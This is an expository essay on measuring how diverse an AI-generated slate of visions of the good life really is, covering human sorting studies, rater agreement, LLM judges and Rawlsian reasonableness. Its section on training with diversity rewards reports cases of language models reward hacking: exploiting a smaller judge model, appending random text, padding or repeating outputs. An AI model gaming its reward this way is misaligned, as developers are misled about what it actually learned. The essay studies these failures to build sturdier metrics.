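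A published checklist is also easy to satisfy. Parfit's division appears in much of the academic literature on well-being, so it is probably common in a language model's training data, and the model can produce one vision per entry on request. Removing theory names before coding exposes visions that differ only in their labels, but not a slate that covers a familiar list well and nothing beyond it. To detect that, a researcher can score the slate on a second typology that the prompt didn't mention. Slate B covers all three of Parfit's kinds, while slate A covers only the objective list. But slate B clearly covers only two of the thirteen ways on Morris's list, carefree enjoyment and obedience to the cosmic purposes. It omits stoic self-control, meditation on the inner life and sympathetic concern for others, among others.

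## Do people judge the visions to be distinct?

The visions in a slate can fill four different cells of a checklist and still seem to readers like the same idea. To find out whether people see them as distinct, a researcher has to show them the visions and ask. The results depend on the form of the question and on who answers it. A careless question can lead to a misleading ranking of slates, just as an embedding model might.

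### Five designs

The table shows how much work five common designs take for a slate of ten visions.

| Design | What each person does | Judgments per person | What it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-set rating | Rates the slate's diversity, for example from 1 to 5 | 1 | One score, which doesn't show which visions overlap |
| Pairs | Decides whether two visions share an outlook | 45 | A similarity for every pair |
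| Odd-one-out triads | Picks the vision that differs most from the other two | 120 | Relative similarities |
| Free sorting | Puts visions with the same outlook into one pile | 1 sort | A number of outlooks and the visions in each |
| Q methodology | Ranks statements by importance | 1 ranking | Groups of people with similar priorities |

A slate of ten visions has 45 pairs and 120 triads, and both numbers grow quickly with the length of the slate. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), ten people each rated all 435 pairs of 30 tools and reptiles.

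Triads are easy to answer because people don't have to decide how similar two visions must be to count as alike. But for the same reason, triads can't show whether one slate is more diverse than another. Someone who reads three visions from a slate has to pick an odd one out, even if she thinks all three share an outlook. Suppose we measure the similarity of two visions by the share of their triads in which she leaves them together. Each triad leaves one of its three pairs together, so the average similarity is 1/3 for every slate. Adding the options "all three share an outlook" and "all three differ" removes this problem.

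Free sorting is probably the best design for counting outlooks. One sort gives a judgment on all 45 pairs, and those judgments can't contradict each other. The share of people who put two visions in the same pile can also be used as a similarity in the Vendi Score or any other formula. People should label their piles, because someone who sorts by setting would make four piles from slate A, and labels such as "sea" and "space" would reveal the mistake. The main weakness is that a vision combining two outlooks has to go into one pile.

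In Q methodology, which William Stephenson introduced in 1935 according to *Exploring subjective constructions of health in China*, researchers instead collect what people say about a topic, select a range of statements and have participants rank them. *Evaluating meaningful impact of Patient and Public Involvement* reports that 40 to 60 people typically rank 20 to 100 statements. Factor analysis then groups the people whose rankings are alike.

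*Content validation of the Well-being of Older People measure (WOOP)* describes a Q study on a topic close to conceptions of the good. Dutch people aged 65 and over ranked 34 statements by their importance to their own well-being and explained their rankings. The analysis found five views. People with one view put autonomy and helping others first and valued mental health as a means to them, while people with another stressed mental well-being, including religion, and a support network. The method can't show how common each view is, because researchers usually pick participants for variety, as *Views on deceased organ donation in the Netherlands* notes.

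A Q study groups people, so it needs adapting to compare visions. Each rater could rank the same statements once for every vision, as a supporter of that vision would. Two visions with nearly identical rankings would have nearly the same priorities. Ranking 34 statements ten times is a lot of work, but it would show differences in emphasis that a yes-or-no question about each pair would miss, such as the mountain farm's greater concern for nature.

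### Form, content and outlook

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, introduced a way to test diversity metrics, including human ratings. They produced sets of texts with controlled levels of diversity, then checked whether each metric's scores reflected those levels.

Their content test separates diversity of content from diversity of form. Crowd workers wrote five responses to a prompt, making them as different as possible, then rephrased one of them five times without changing its content. Both sets vary in form, but only the first varies in content. Ten other workers rated each set's diversity from 1 to 5. The table gives the rank correlation between each metric and the true level of content diversity.

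| Task | Human ratings | Sentence-BERT embeddings | Share of distinct word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story endings | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Replies to Reddit comments | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Completions of three-word prompts | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.33 |

People did best on every task, though embeddings came close on the Reddit replies. When Tevet and Berant varied a model's temperature instead, counts of distinct word sequences correlated with temperature more strongly than people's judgments did (0.76 to 0.91, compared with 0.69 to 0.81). They concluded that temperature mostly changes the form of the text.

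Tevet and Berant also compared rating a whole set at once with rating every pair in it. For sets of five, rating pairs cost three times as much, and the ratings correlated less strongly with temperature (0.74 against 0.81). This is weak evidence against rating visions in pairs, because they tested pairs only on differences in temperature, not content.

Outlook is distinct from both form and content. Slate A's fishing crews and space residents do different things in different places, so people rating content diversity would probably score the slate highly. Tevet and Berant found that asking explicitly about content gained little over asking about diversity in general, presumably because most people already take "diverse" to mean diverse in content. Few would take it to mean diverse in outlook, so a question about visions has to mention outlook explicitly.

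In October 2026, Ba and colleagues tested PLDiv, their score based on the minimum spanning tree, against Tevet and Berant's human ratings. For each task, they scored about 200 sets of ten responses with five embedding models. PLDiv matched the ratings well on replies and prompt completions but less well on story endings. Of the story sets, 58% contained word-for-word duplicates, which add nothing to PLDiv, and the ratings correlated strongly (0.82) with the number of unique responses.

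When Ba and colleagues kept only the 85 story sets without copies, PLDiv's correlation with the ratings ranged from 0.55 to 0.63 across five embedding models, and the Vendi Score's ranged from 0.54 to 0.59. PLDiv's correlation was higher with every embedding model, but never by more than about 0.03, and they added this analysis after seeing the weaker result. The rated sets were generated by varying the temperature of language models from 2019, so they differ mostly in form. The comparison is no evidence that PLDiv would match people's judgments of outlooks.

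### Why raters disagree

Like Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement, but it also handles more than two raters, missing answers and ordered scales:

Alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) asked people which of two arguments was more persuasive, and any two of them agreed 56% of the time. Chance would produce about 50% agreement, so alpha is roughly 1 − 0.44/0.50 = 0.12. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), two people also chose the same answer 56% of the time, but they used a five-point scale, where chance agreement is rarer, and their kappa was 0.43.

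Tay and colleagues had people compare opinions in reviews on a scale from "completely different" to "completely same". Agreement (alpha) was 0.54 for laptops and 0.62 for restaurants. It stayed about the same, at 0.52 and 0.67, when they merged the scale into broadly different and broadly similar, but fell to 0.25 and 0.31 when they kept the two extremes and merged everything between. People agreed more on whether two opinions were broadly alike than on whether they were completely the same. An equivalence rule that requires the same goods, reasons and ranking depends on judging complete sameness, so agreement on it may well be low.

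Careful raters can disagree because each has a stable but different view of what resembles what. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people questions such as "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" about animals or American politicians. Each person answered 36 questions about one animal or politician, twice. People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, but two people chosen at random agreed only 50% of the time. People also overestimated how many others would agree with them, so a researcher who sorts a slate alone will probably overestimate how many people would sort it the same way.

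One reason is that similarity depends on the respect in which people compare things. Suppose a slate of ten includes the visions of a Sufi, a Calvinist and a Hasidic Jew. An outsider might put all three in a pile called "obey God" and count eight outlooks. A believer might see three different aims (union with God, God's glory and the sanctification of daily life) and count ten. If half the raters are outsiders and half are believers, the average count is nine and each pair of religious visions has a similarity of 0.5, though no rater counted nine outlooks or thought any of these pairs half similar. Researchers don't seem to have tested this on religious outlooks, but they could easily check it by reporting the piles separately for each group.

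### Lay readers, philosophers and adherents

Who should rate the visions depends on what the slate is for. If members of the public will choose from it, their judgment matters most, because a distinction they can't see gives them no extra choice. But they may overlook differences in the reasons behind the visions, especially when two visions praise the same goods.

Philosophers are practiced at noticing such differences, but training also changes how people distinguish concepts. Marti and colleagues cite research showing that philosophers view "knowledge" differently from other people. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) reports that people agree little about what defines a concept, even within a group of experts. A panel of philosophers might find four outlooks where ordinary readers find two, and a researcher should report both numbers.

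Adherents are the best judges of whether a vision states their own view and whether two visions from their tradition differ. They may be worse at judging visions from other traditions. A devout reader could group the town devoted to pleasure and the town where people get what they want together as "selfish", just as an outsider merges the religious visions. So it makes sense to have adherents judge the visions closest to their own view and a mixed panel sort the whole slate.

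### What the instructions must control

Most of the necessary controls concern the texts. The visions should be about the same length, because a longer one can include more goods and so look more different. They should also share a style and, if possible, a setting. Tay and colleagues similarly paired review sentences about the same product feature, which left the opinion as the main difference.

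Researchers should remove the names of traditions, such as "Stoic" and "Buddhist", before people judge the visions, just as they should before coders apply a checklist. But they should keep God in the vision of a town that obeys God, because God is part of the outlook. They could also run the study with and without the names. If the count of outlooks is lower without them, some of the apparent diversity came from the names.

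In pilot studies, Tevet and Berant found that people rated a set as less diverse when its quality was poor. They therefore had workers rate the quality of one response first, then told them to ignore quality when rating diversity. Each worker also had to write a response before rating, to make sure they had read the prompt. Raters struggled with sets of more than ten responses, even though each was a single sentence, so ten full visions may be too many for one sitting.

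A question about two visions might read:

*Imagine one person who holds the view in text 1 and another who holds the view in text 2. Would they agree about what makes a life good, and why? Ignore the setting, the writing and whether you like either view.*

- They would name the same goods, for the same reasons.
- They would name the same goods, for different reasons.
- They would name different goods, or rank them differently.
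- The texts don't say enough to tell.

Raters should then write down the good or reason that differs. Someone who writes "one is in space" has compared the settings instead. A careful rater might choose the last option for every pair in slate A, since none of its visions gives a reason. That would show that the visions need rewriting before anyone can fully compare their outlooks.

The study should include a few pairs with known answers, such as one outlook in two settings or two outlooks in one village. Tay and colleagues used control pairs to exclude inaccurate raters.

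### When can an LLM judge stand in for people?

People can sort one slate of ten quickly, so an LLM judge is mainly useful to researchers who need to score hundreds of slates. Its reliability varies with the task. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three LLM judges and three people rated the stance of 200 texts, and the two groups' median ratings correlated at 0.85. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), people and a judge rated how strongly a response emphasised particular values, and their ratings correlated at only 0.48. Part of the gap arises because individual ratings are noisier than medians, but rating values is closer to identifying an outlook than rating stance is.

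Agreement between LLM judges is a poor substitute for checking them against people. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two LLM judges comparing research ideas agreed with each other 82% of the time, while people agreed with each other 44% of the time. The LLM judges matched people in only about 65% of cases, though most mismatches involved ties rather than opposite preferences.

Having one model play many raters doesn't solve the problem either. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) put Marti and colleagues' similarity questions to ten small models under different personas, and none came close to the conceptual diversity of real people. Current models may do better, but a simulated panel could easily miss the split between believers and outsiders.

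Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a formal test for LLM judges in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. At least three people rate 50 to 100 items. The researcher sets one person aside and checks whether the judge or that person agrees better with the others, then repeats this for each person. The judge passes if it does well enough against at least half of them, after a small allowance for its lower cost.

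*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to studies in which different people rate different items, as they would if adherents judged only the visions closest to their own. The program repeatedly draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the judge's and recalculates alpha. By default, the judge may increase disagreement by at most a tenth. For example, if the human alpha is 0.40, disagreement is 0.60, so alpha may fall by 0.06, to 0.34. The judge passes only if the data rule out a larger fall with 95% confidence. About 100 items are often enough for the test.

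Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets. Even with the best prompt for each case, the models passed in only 95 of 201 combinations, so a judge that works for one task needs to be tested again for another. They recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. In their simulations, a judge that answered at random could pass when alpha was below 0.1.

Passing the test with a mixed group of raters isn't enough for a model that judges slates of values. When Omar and colleagues pooled all the raters in a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed. Only one of them passed in all 13 demographic groups, and the other three failed among Latinx raters. The test also can't detect errors that the judge shares with the human raters. If the raters are all outsiders who see one religious outlook where there are several, a judge that makes the same mistake will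 pass.

Another reason to check unfamiliar views separately is that if they appear in only five of 100 test pairs, a model judge could get all five wrong and still be right 95% of the time. The researcher should collect about 100 pairs for each tradition that matters, have at least three adherents rate each pair, and run the test separately for each tradition. Some pairs should come from within the tradition, such as a Sufi vision with a Calvinist one, because outsiders are most likely to misjudge those. For a tradition with few available raters, Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that compares the model with a single expert. If the model fails for one tradition, people should judge that tradition's visions and the model can judge the rest.

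## How can a slate score well while sharing one outlook?

Slate A's four visions share one outlook, but the slate has a Vendi Score of 3.26 on full embeddings because the embeddings reflect the visions' different settings, such as the boats and the space station. A model can also raise a score without adding an outlook by rewording its visions, attaching the names of different traditions to them, writing more of them, or writing nonsense. Training on a score makes all of this more likely.

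### Settings and wording

Stories set in different countries are a large-scale version of slate A. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (Rettberg and Wigers, 2025) examines 50 stories that GPT-4o mini wrote for each of 236 countries. The Norwegian stories had fjords and the Israeli and Palestinian ones had olive trees. But nearly everywhere, someone in a small town solved a minor problem by reviving a tradition and organising a community event. That plot implies an outlook in which stability and shared heritage make life go well. The prompt didn't ask for variety, so the result shows what the model writes by default.

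*Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of this variation is on the surface. Five models wrote children's stories on 125 topics, such as corruption and recognition, for 193 nationalities. The researchers then removed the words most associated with each nationality until a classifier could no longer tell the nationalities apart. This required removing 9% to 17% of the vocabulary, and the remaining text was more similar across nationalities than the original stories were. The method compares sequences of words, so it detects a shared template more directly than shared values.

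In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) found that stories from ten models were consistently more similar to one another than human stories were, even though a frontier model's typical story resembles an individual human one. Neither a higher temperature nor negative prompting (telling the model what to avoid) reduced this similarity much.

Paraphrasing can raise a slate's score even when the setting stays the same. Suppose again that values account for a fifth of each embedding, and that rewording a vision leaves a surface similarity of 0.6. Four paraphrases of slate B's vision about pleasure would have a pairwise similarity of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68 and a Vendi Score of 2.26. Slate B, which has four outlooks in nearly identical wording, scores 1.80.

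### Labels, length and nonsense

Visions labelled Stoic, Buddhist and Christian might all advise people to keep close friends, do satisfying work and spend time outdoors. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, found similar repetition in data designed to be pluralistic. They started from ValuePrism, a collection of social situations with machine-written perspectives that human annotators had reviewed. It lists values, rights and duties for each situation, so one idea can appear as both a right and a duty. Of the 31,028 situations they processed, 16,123 had at least one redundant perspective.

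A longer slate raises coverage because each added item is another chance of a match. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded for the share of human criticisms its critiques matched, and that learned to write too many critiques. The researchers then tried a score that also penalised unmatched critiques, but late in training the model began repeating critiques word for word.

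Nonsense can be very diverse, and *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) shows how easily it passes a single check. The paper studies diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in steps instead of writing it from left to right. To evaluate these models, developers often use a second language model to calculate the perplexity of their output, which is lower for more predictable text. They usually also check that each sample contains a variety of words.

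Franca and Tong built four generators that use only counts of common words and phrases. One of them, Periodic-400, cycles through the 400 most common tokens (words or parts of words) and produces the same text every time.

| Source | Perplexity (lower is better) | Word variety within a sample | Overlap between samples | Resemblance to real text (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real web text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 0.050 | 1.000 |
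| Plaid, a trained model | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.051 | 0.896 |
| Periodic-400 | 19.6 | 5.93 | 1.000 | 0.004 |
| Mirror | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.053 | 0.006 |

Periodic-400 scores better than the trained model on perplexity and has the most varied vocabulary of any source in the study, but it fails a check for overlap between samples. Mirror, which outputs random common words and then repeats them in the same order, passes that check too and fails only when compared with real text.

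Slate A resembles Periodic-400 in that each vision looks varied on its own. A score that rates visions one at a time can't detect that all four name the same goods. Franca and Tong prove that the average of such ratings is highest when every item is a copy of the best-rated one.

Individual ratings still help detect nonsense. Three of the four LLM judges in the study placed all four generators below every trained model. A researcher therefore needs one check on each vision and another on the differences between visions.

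| Change that leaves the outlook the same | Scores it can raise | Scores that mostly resist it |
|---|---|---|
| New settings and names | Embedding distances, Vendi Score, ratings of content diversity | Judgments of whether two visions share an outlook |
| Paraphrase | Counts of distinct word sequences, embedding distances | Human ratings of content diversity |
| Labels from different traditions | Checklist coverage, an LLM judge's count | Checklist coding with the names removed |
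| More or longer visions | Coverage, sum of distances, tree length, Vendi Score | Leinster and Cobbold's measure, comparisons at equal length |
| Incoherent visions | Any score based on distances alone | Validity, ratings by people who hold the view |
| Training or selection on a score | That score and close relatives of it | Scores with a different source of similarities |

### Evidence from mathematical solutions

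The closest controlled evidence comes from mathematics, where a shared approach is easier to define than a shared outlook. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) say two correct solutions differ in approach if they use different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently or view it differently, for example through coordinates instead of classical geometry.

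Researchers collected 80 pairs of correct, model-written solutions to 20 problems. Two of 17 annotators labeled each pair as using the same approach or different ones. They agreed on 80% of pairs, and the researchers settled the rest. Standard distances, based on shared word pairs or on embeddings, often conflicted with these labels. They were large for some pairs that used the same approach and small for some that used different ones.

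One cause is text that nearly every solution contains, such as restated conditions and routine steps. Word overlap between correct solutions was about 61% on the median problem, and both distances were much less informative on problems with more overlap. The shared opening words in slate B have the same effect.

The other cause is paraphrase. Lee and colleagues had each solution rewritten without changing its approach, first with small edits such as turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0, then with a new format as well. The small edits alone moved solutions that shared an approach further apart than unedited solutions that took different approaches. The comparison is slightly uneven, since rewriting the solutions with different approaches would probably have increased their distances too, but such edits should barely affect a measure of approach.

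To study larger sets, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort solutions by approach. It matched the human labels on 85% of the 80 pairs. These matches included 62 of the 64 pairs on which both annotators had agreed but only 6 of the 16 on which they had disagreed, so the model was reliable only on clear cases. With early versions of the prompt, it split solutions too finely. In the final version, they told it to merge two solutions if the same one-sentence explanation of why the method works would fit both. This would also be a good rule for visions.

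They then tested five diversity metrics on pairs of four-solution sets, in three tiers:

1. One approach against two.
2. Two approaches against three.
3. Three approaches against four.

The metrics usually ranked the sets correctly in the first tier, but their accuracy fell substantially in the second and third. This pattern held with a different embedding model and with harder problems. For slates, this suggests that a metric's score might rise when a second outlook is added but not when a fourth is. Even the first-tier accuracy may not hold for slate A, because solutions that share an approach tend to look alike and slate A's visions don't.

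### Training on a diversity score

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to give answers that earn a high reward. This tends to narrow the range of answers, so some developers add a reward for diversity. Lee and colleagues tested three such rewards. DQO, from *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), measures diversity by the distances between answers' embeddings. The other two are versions of DIVER, from *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025). One measures differences in wording, and the other measures differences in equations.

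The table shows how many distinct approaches GPT-5.2 found, on average, in 16 correct solutions to a problem. The models have 3 or 7 billion parameters.

| Training | 7B | 3B, first run | 3B, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 1.96 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 1.76 | 1.79 | 1.71 |
| DQO | 1.51 | 1.85 | 1.69 |
| DIVER, wording | 1.52 | 1.52 | 1.61 |
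| DIVER, equations | 1.57 | 1.88 | 1.75 |

At 7B, all three diversity rewards left fewer approaches than ordinary training did. At 3B, two of the rewards did slightly better than ordinary training in the first run, but over three runs the methods differed about as little as repeated runs of a single method. The counts also depended on the judge. In the first 3B run of DIVER with the wording reward, Claude Sonnet 5 found 1.76 approaches and GPT-5.2 found 1.52. The 7B figures come from one run and one judge, so they are weak evidence that diversity rewards do harm. There is firmer evidence that none of the rewards preserved the base model's range of approaches.

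DIVER preserved the wording and equation scores it rewarded. Between steps 25 and 100 of training, 80.6% of the gain in its wording score came from greater differences in wording between solutions that used the same approach. A model trained to write slates whose entries have distant embeddings could likewise keep one outlook throughout and invent stranger settings for it.

To limit exploitation, DIVER gives its bonus only to correct solutions and reduces it over time. This stops a model from giving up accuracy for diversity, but it doesn't ensure that the diversity is real. In tests of DQO on school mathematics, the model learned to give the correct answer and then add random text. When the researchers multiplied the diversity reward by the response's similarity to the question, the model switched to random text that superficially resembled the question. The problem disappeared when a reward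 model evaluated the quality of the whole response.

Directly rewarding a variety of approaches seems the obvious remedy. When a small model took a majority vote over 16 solutions, it was right 58.1% of the time if all 16 used one approach and 64.9% if they were spread over four. Lee and colleagues therefore used an LLM judge to group the solutions by approach during training, and gave each correct solution a reward of 1/√n, where n is the size of its group. For example, each of four correct solutions gets 0.5 if they form a single group, or 1 if they are all in separate groups.

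GPT-5.2 was too expensive to use during training, so a smaller Qwen model did the grouping. The number of approaches fell 18% from the base model's level by the Qwen judge's count, but 38% by GPT-5.2's count, from 2.30 to 1.43. Ordinary training left 1.79 by GPT-5.2's count. GPT-5.2 counted more approaches than Qwen before training, but fewer within the first few steps. Two other reward formulas gave similar results. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to exploit the Qwen judge's preferences. Accuracy was slightly higher than with ordinary training, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

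This experiment tested only the 3B model, and a stronger judge might be harder to exploit. But Qwen had the same instructions as GPT-5.2, so a well-written prompt alone is not enough protection.

### Does an Overton-coverage reward escape the problem?

Fu and colleagues trained models to give several perspectives in one answer, which makes their work more relevant to slates. After removing most of the redundant perspectives from their data and having a language model write some new ones, they used this reward:

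Reward = coverage (up to 1.5) + uniqueness (up to 0.3) + format (up to 0.2)

A retrained embedding model decides which reference perspectives an answer covers. Each perspective in the answer can match only one reference, and vice versa. Uniqueness is the share of perspectives left after merging near-duplicates. Beginning each perspective with "In the perspective of" and a name earns part of the format reward.

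The reward prevents some exploitation. Random text matches no reference, so it scores zero for coverage. Without the uniqueness term, answers kept getting longer, which Fu and colleagues describe as a form of reward hacking. Adding the term stabilised length without reducing coverage, but giving uniqueness as much weight as coverage reduced coverage considerably.

Results on other metrics also suggest that part of the improvement is real. The best of the trained models, with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.428 on OvertonBench, up from 0.337 with prompting alone. The three smaller models gained 0.03 to 0.05. An LLM judge produced these scores by deciding whether each answer contains at least one perspective that matches the participant's. This question suits slates better than the original benchmark's, but the scores can't be compared with the original ones.

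The models gained more on the data they had trained for. On a test of whether an answer implies the reference perspectives, the 8B model beat GPT-5.4 by 47.2 to 39.2, but GPT-5.4 was slightly ahead on OvertonBench, at 0.441. Some of what the model learned was probably the style of the reference set, which is largely machine-written.

Labels remain a weakness. One published answer gives ten perspectives on playing video games when there is no work to do. A strict reader could sort them into four:

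- Gaming brings enjoyment and rest (happiness, work-life balance, duty to self-care).
- People should be productive (productivity, responsibility, duty to contribute).
- People may spend their free time as they like (autonomy, right to leisure, right to privacy).
- Gaming develops skills (personal growth).

The uniqueness reward depends on embedding similarity, so a model can satisfy it just by varying labels and wording. If the reference set also lists one idea under several labels, the coverage reward encourages the model to do the same. Fu and colleagues' method seems to solve the length problem, but not the problem of one idea appearing under several labels.

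### Paraphrase every vision and rescore

A simple first test is to paraphrase every vision in the slate and compare the slate's new score with that of the same number of paraphrases of a single vision. The second score is a floor because it reflects wording alone, and a slate that only reworded one vision would score about the same. With the invented figures above, the floor is 2.26. Paraphrasing slate B would reduce its surface similarity from 0.95 to 0.6 and raise its Vendi Score from 1.80 to 2.85, which is above the floor.

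Slate A would wrongly pass, with a score of about 3.26, because a paraphrase of the fishing village still mentions boats. A model could game this test the same way, by varying settings instead of words.

### Strip each vision to one sentence

Rewriting each vision as one sentence on what is good and why lowered slate A's Vendi Score from 3.26 to 1.26 in the earlier example. This also works as a test if the sentences leave out labels such as "Stoic". A large drop means that most of the original score came from surface differences between the visions. If the test only masks words, it is worth adding Bhatt and colleagues' control, which masks the same number of random words for comparison, to separate the effect of removing particular words from that of removing any words.

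Whoever writes the sentences should see one vision at a time, so that they don't invent contrasts, and should quote supporting words as in checklist coding. A model could game the test by adding a reason that is unrelated to the rest of the vision. For example, the fishing village vision might end with "life here is good because the crews obey God" after three paragraphs about friendship and carved boats. To detect this, the researcher can delete that line and ask readers to infer the reason from the rest. This check only works for longer visions, so it can't be used on slate B, where each vision is a single sentence.

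### Make every vision decide the same trade-offs

Visions that sound alike can imply different judgments when two goods conflict. The researcher therefore writes several hard cases and asks whether, according to each vision, a certain change would make life better. A reader answers from the vision's text alone and may choose "not stated".

| Would life go better if people… | Slate A: village, station, megacity | Slate A: farm | Slate B: pleasure | Slate B: wants | Slate B: God | Slate B: abilities |
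|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| took a drug that made life more pleasant, though they don't want it and would stop using their skills? | No | No | Yes | No | Not stated | No |
| gave up a difficult art, as they want to, without enjoying life any more or less? | Not stated | Not stated | No | Yes | Not stated | No |
| kept a fast that God commands, though they neither want nor enjoy it and it develops no ability? | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
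| flooded a wild valley to power studios that would develop their talents, with no effect on enjoyment or on how far they get what they want? | Not stated | No | No | No | Not stated | Yes |

Two visions conflict if the answer to the same case is "yes" under one and "no" under the other. All six pairs conflict in slate B, and none do in slate A. The farm's "no" to flooding the valley assumes that nature ranks above the farm's other goods, and the other three visions don't specify a ranking of their goods.

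The researcher can then ask the model to extend each vision until it settles every case. If the village, station and megacity all chose the studios, three of slate A's six pairs would conflict, and the slate would have two outlooks. If the answers were the same for all four visions, that would be good evidence that only the settings differ. Readers should record the reasons as well as the verdicts.

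These four cases suit slate B's outlooks, but none involves loyalty to family, so two visions that disagreed only about that would look the same. People with a range of outlooks should help write the cases.

If a model is given the cases in advance, it could assign different answers to its visions. The researcher can make this harder by drawing cases from a large pool after the slate is finished. The researcher can also show readers only the original vision and ask them to predict the answers in its extension. If their predictions are no better than guesses, the answers probably don't follow from the outlook. An odd enough outlook could still conflict with all the others, so this test doesn't replace a check on validity.

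### Hold back one metric

Lee and colleagues discovered that their model had exploited the Qwen judge only because they also used a judge that was not used in training. Anyone who trains a model on a diversity score should likewise keep at least one metric out of training.

The reserved metric needs a different source of similarities from the training metric, not just a different formula. Franca and Tong found that four ways of comparing generated text with real text gave nearly identical rankings when they used the same embedding model. Changing the embedding model moved one text generator from second place to ninth. So if a developer trains on the Vendi Score, mean distance calculated from the same embeddings is a poor check. Human sorting or the trade-off test would be much better.

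The same precaution applies when a developer selects among slates. Suppose a developer generates 100 slates and publishes the one with the highest score. If real diversity and surface variation contribute equally and independently to the spread of scores, and both follow a bell curve, only about half of the winner's lead over the average slate comes from real diversity. The developer can use a reserved metric to estimate that share.

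A reserved metric offers less protection when it is used repeatedly. A developer who checks it after every training run and keeps the best-scoring model is selecting on it too. Two judges may also share a bias, and a model that exploits it would score well with both. It is safer to use the reserved metric once, at the end, and to have people sort a sample of the slates where it differs most from the training score.

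## Is a more diverse slate a better one?

Making a slate more diverse doesn't always improve it, even when the diversity is real. In slate B, pleasure and getting what one wants are fairly close. Replacing getting what one wants with a town where life is good because the strong torment the weak would make the slate more diverse, but few people would call it better. Whether a change improves a slate depends on which conceptions belong in it, how much room each one gets and what the slate is for.

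### Which conceptions should count?

Rawls's answer starts from what he called reasonable pluralism. *Reasonable pluralism* (Mandle and Reidy, 2014) describes this as the thesis that people who can think freely will arrive at religious, philosophical and moral doctrines that can't be reconciled, and not only because some of them are selfish or careless. *Public Reason*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists the causes Rawls gave, including that evidence is often complex, concepts are vague, and people's experiences affect how they weigh values. A Sufi and a hedonist can therefore disagree completely and both be reasonable.

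For Rawls, being reasonable also has a moral side. Reasonable people propose fair terms of cooperation and keep to them as long as others do. In *Public Reason Revisited*, he rejects as unreasonable doctrines that conflict with this reciprocity.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) has a looser rule for reasonable answers. It requires only that an answer have suggestive evidence or that "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. It's hard to say what would count as evidence that pleasure or obedience to God makes a life good, so whether a conception of the good passes depends mostly on whether enough people would agree with it.

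Three invented conceptions show where the two approaches differ:

- **A cruel one.** A society is good when the strong dominate the weak, because power over others is the highest human achievement.
- **A rare one.** A life is best spent alone in silence, because only silence lets a person know God. Two hundred hermits believe this.
- **A new one.** A life goes well if it leaves later generations with better questions, because shared curiosity gives human existence its point. Suppose nobody holds this view yet.

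The cruel conception is coherent, but it fails Rawls's test because it rejects fair terms. Most philosophers who share his approach would agree, since they don't think a law against murder has to be acceptable to people who want to murder. Under Sorensen and colleagues' rule, whether a conception counts as reasonable depends on how many people hold it. The belief that one caste exists to serve another would count as reasonable in a country where a third of people held it.

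However, Rawls designed his test to decide who must be able to accept a society's political rules, and including a vision in a slate doesn't impose it on anyone. A historian studying how people have justified slavery needs the cruel vision, but someone choosing values for an AI system probably doesn't, except as a warning.

The hermits pass Rawls's test if they are willing to live on fair terms with everyone else, because his definition of a reasonable person doesn't require a minimum number of adherents. He did consider numbers when describing the doctrines that should be able to agree on political principles. *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political* quotes his qualification that these doctrines are "likely to persist over generations" and to gain "a sizable body of adherents". Under Sorensen and colleagues' rule, the hermits fail if the population is a country and pass if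 it is a group of monastic orders.

The new conception could still qualify under both phrases, since a view can be one that people "would agree" with, or one likely to gain adherents, before they have heard of it. A researcher can test this by showing them the conception. But Rawls also expected a reasonable doctrine to draw on an established intellectual tradition, according to al-Gharbi's *From Political Liberalism to Para-Liberalism* (2016), and a completely new one might not. Wu and Bodhwani's validity fraction would always count the new conception as an error, since no existing reference set contains it.

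Tradition is one of several intellectual standards on al-Gharbi's list. The others require a doctrine to be more or less consistent, able to rank its values when they conflict, and responsive to evidence. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects that many popular and harmless doctrines don't meet these standards, and would keep only the ethical standards. Al-Gharbi goes further and argues from psychological research that nobody's real outlook meets the intellectual ones. *Perfectionism, Reasonableness, and Respect* (2014) treats the choice between a purely ethical test and a partly intellectual one as an unresolved ambiguity in the idea of reasonableness.

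The choice matters because researchers may be tempted to have an LLM judge remove "incoherent" visions. The judge might keep the hedonist town, which has one simple principle, and delete an ordinary believer's mixture of duty, family and hope. An ethical test plus a check that readers understand the vision seems safer. The researcher should publish the test and a list of the visions it removed.

### Equal space or proportional space?

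Once the researcher has decided which conceptions count, a slate can treat them equally or in proportion to their support. Weighted Overton scores use proportional weighting to measure a slate, counting each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it. A method called generative social choice uses proportional weighting to write the slate.

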